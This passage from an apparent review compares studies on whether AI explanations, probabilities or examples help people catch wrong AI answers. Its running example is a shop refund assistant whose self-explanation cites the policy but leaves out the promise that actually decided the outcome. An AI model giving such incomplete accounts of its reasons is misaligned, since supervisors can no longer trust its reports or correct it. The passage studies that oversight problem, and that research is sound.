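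The second study divided 100 students into five groups and gave each student ten puzzles. Four groups saw an AI answer to each puzzle, and four of the ten answers were wrong. Students who saw a written explanation replaced 16.2 percent of the wrong AI answers with the correct one, while those who saw the AI's probability for each option replaced 37.5 percent. The gap in this measure, called error recovery, was much larger than the gap in overall accuracy, which works out to 57.0 percent for the explanation group and 60.5 percent for the probability group.

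The differences in recovery across the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The comparison also breaks the rule about identical replies, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers for the explanation group, while DCNet, a network designed for such puzzles, supplied them for the probability group. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to spot than DCNet's even without an explanation.

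In the third study, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied all the AI answers, and again four in ten were wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
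| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the written explanations did best on every measure. Students who saw them were more accurate than ChatGPT-5, which scored 60 percent, but still missed more than half of its errors. The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, so one may be a copying mistake.

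In the latest version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues conclude that no single kind of support is best for every task. They suggest that words suit logic questions better than shapes, and note that ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers, which made its probabilities less useful as a warning. They acknowledge that the models, explanations and probabilities all changed along with the task, so their experiments can't show which difference mattered.

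### Why the results conflict

Written explanations made people worse at catching errors when checking facts, but better at catching them on logic questions. This is probably because a logic question contains everything needed to check the explanation, whereas the crowdworkers who saw only GPT-3.5's explanation could do little more than look for contradictions. Visual puzzles also contain everything needed, but the reader has to translate each sentence of the explanation back into shapes.

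Access to evidence may not be enough to help readers. Si and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding Wikipedia paragraphs to an explanation, whereas clickable sources did help in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The ten paragraphs averaged almost 1,900 words in total, so checking took a lot of effort. The groups of 16 people were also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. None of these experiments varied how easy an explanation was to check while keeping everything else the same, so it remains a guess that ease of checking explains the results.

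If that is right, a self-explanation could help the shop's supervisor catch a wrong refund. The supervisor can compare "the kettle is faulty, so the exception applies" with the customer's message and the policy, and would notice if the customer never mentioned a fault. The same check would not reveal that the promise decided the outcome when the refund was correct anyway.

Results on natural-language and example-based explanations conflict for a different reason: the two studies used tasks that called for different kinds of information. Prototypes did best when people had to predict the output for an edited input while seeing the original input and its prototype. Rationales did better in InterroLang, where people guessed the output that the rationale was written to justify.

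None of these studies compares natural-language explanations with similar examples as ways to explain replies in open conversation. InterroLang uses dialogue to explain a classifier, and participants in Cox's study had only one short exchange about each problem and saw no examples. The closest evidence on conversation is a loan-approval study by He and colleagues, cited by Cox and colleagues. Dialogue-based explanations increased people's understanding and trust compared with ordinary explanations, but also made them rely too much on the system's recommendations.

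The shop could run the missing comparison with its own supervisors. One group would see the assistant's self-explanations, another would see similar conversations of about the same total length, including at least one refusal, and a third would see neither. All three would review the same refund decisions, many of them wrong, and say whether the policy allows each refund and what the assistant would have done without the promise. The group that sees self-explanations might well answer the first question better than the others and the second worse, because the self-explanations cite the policy and leave out the promise.
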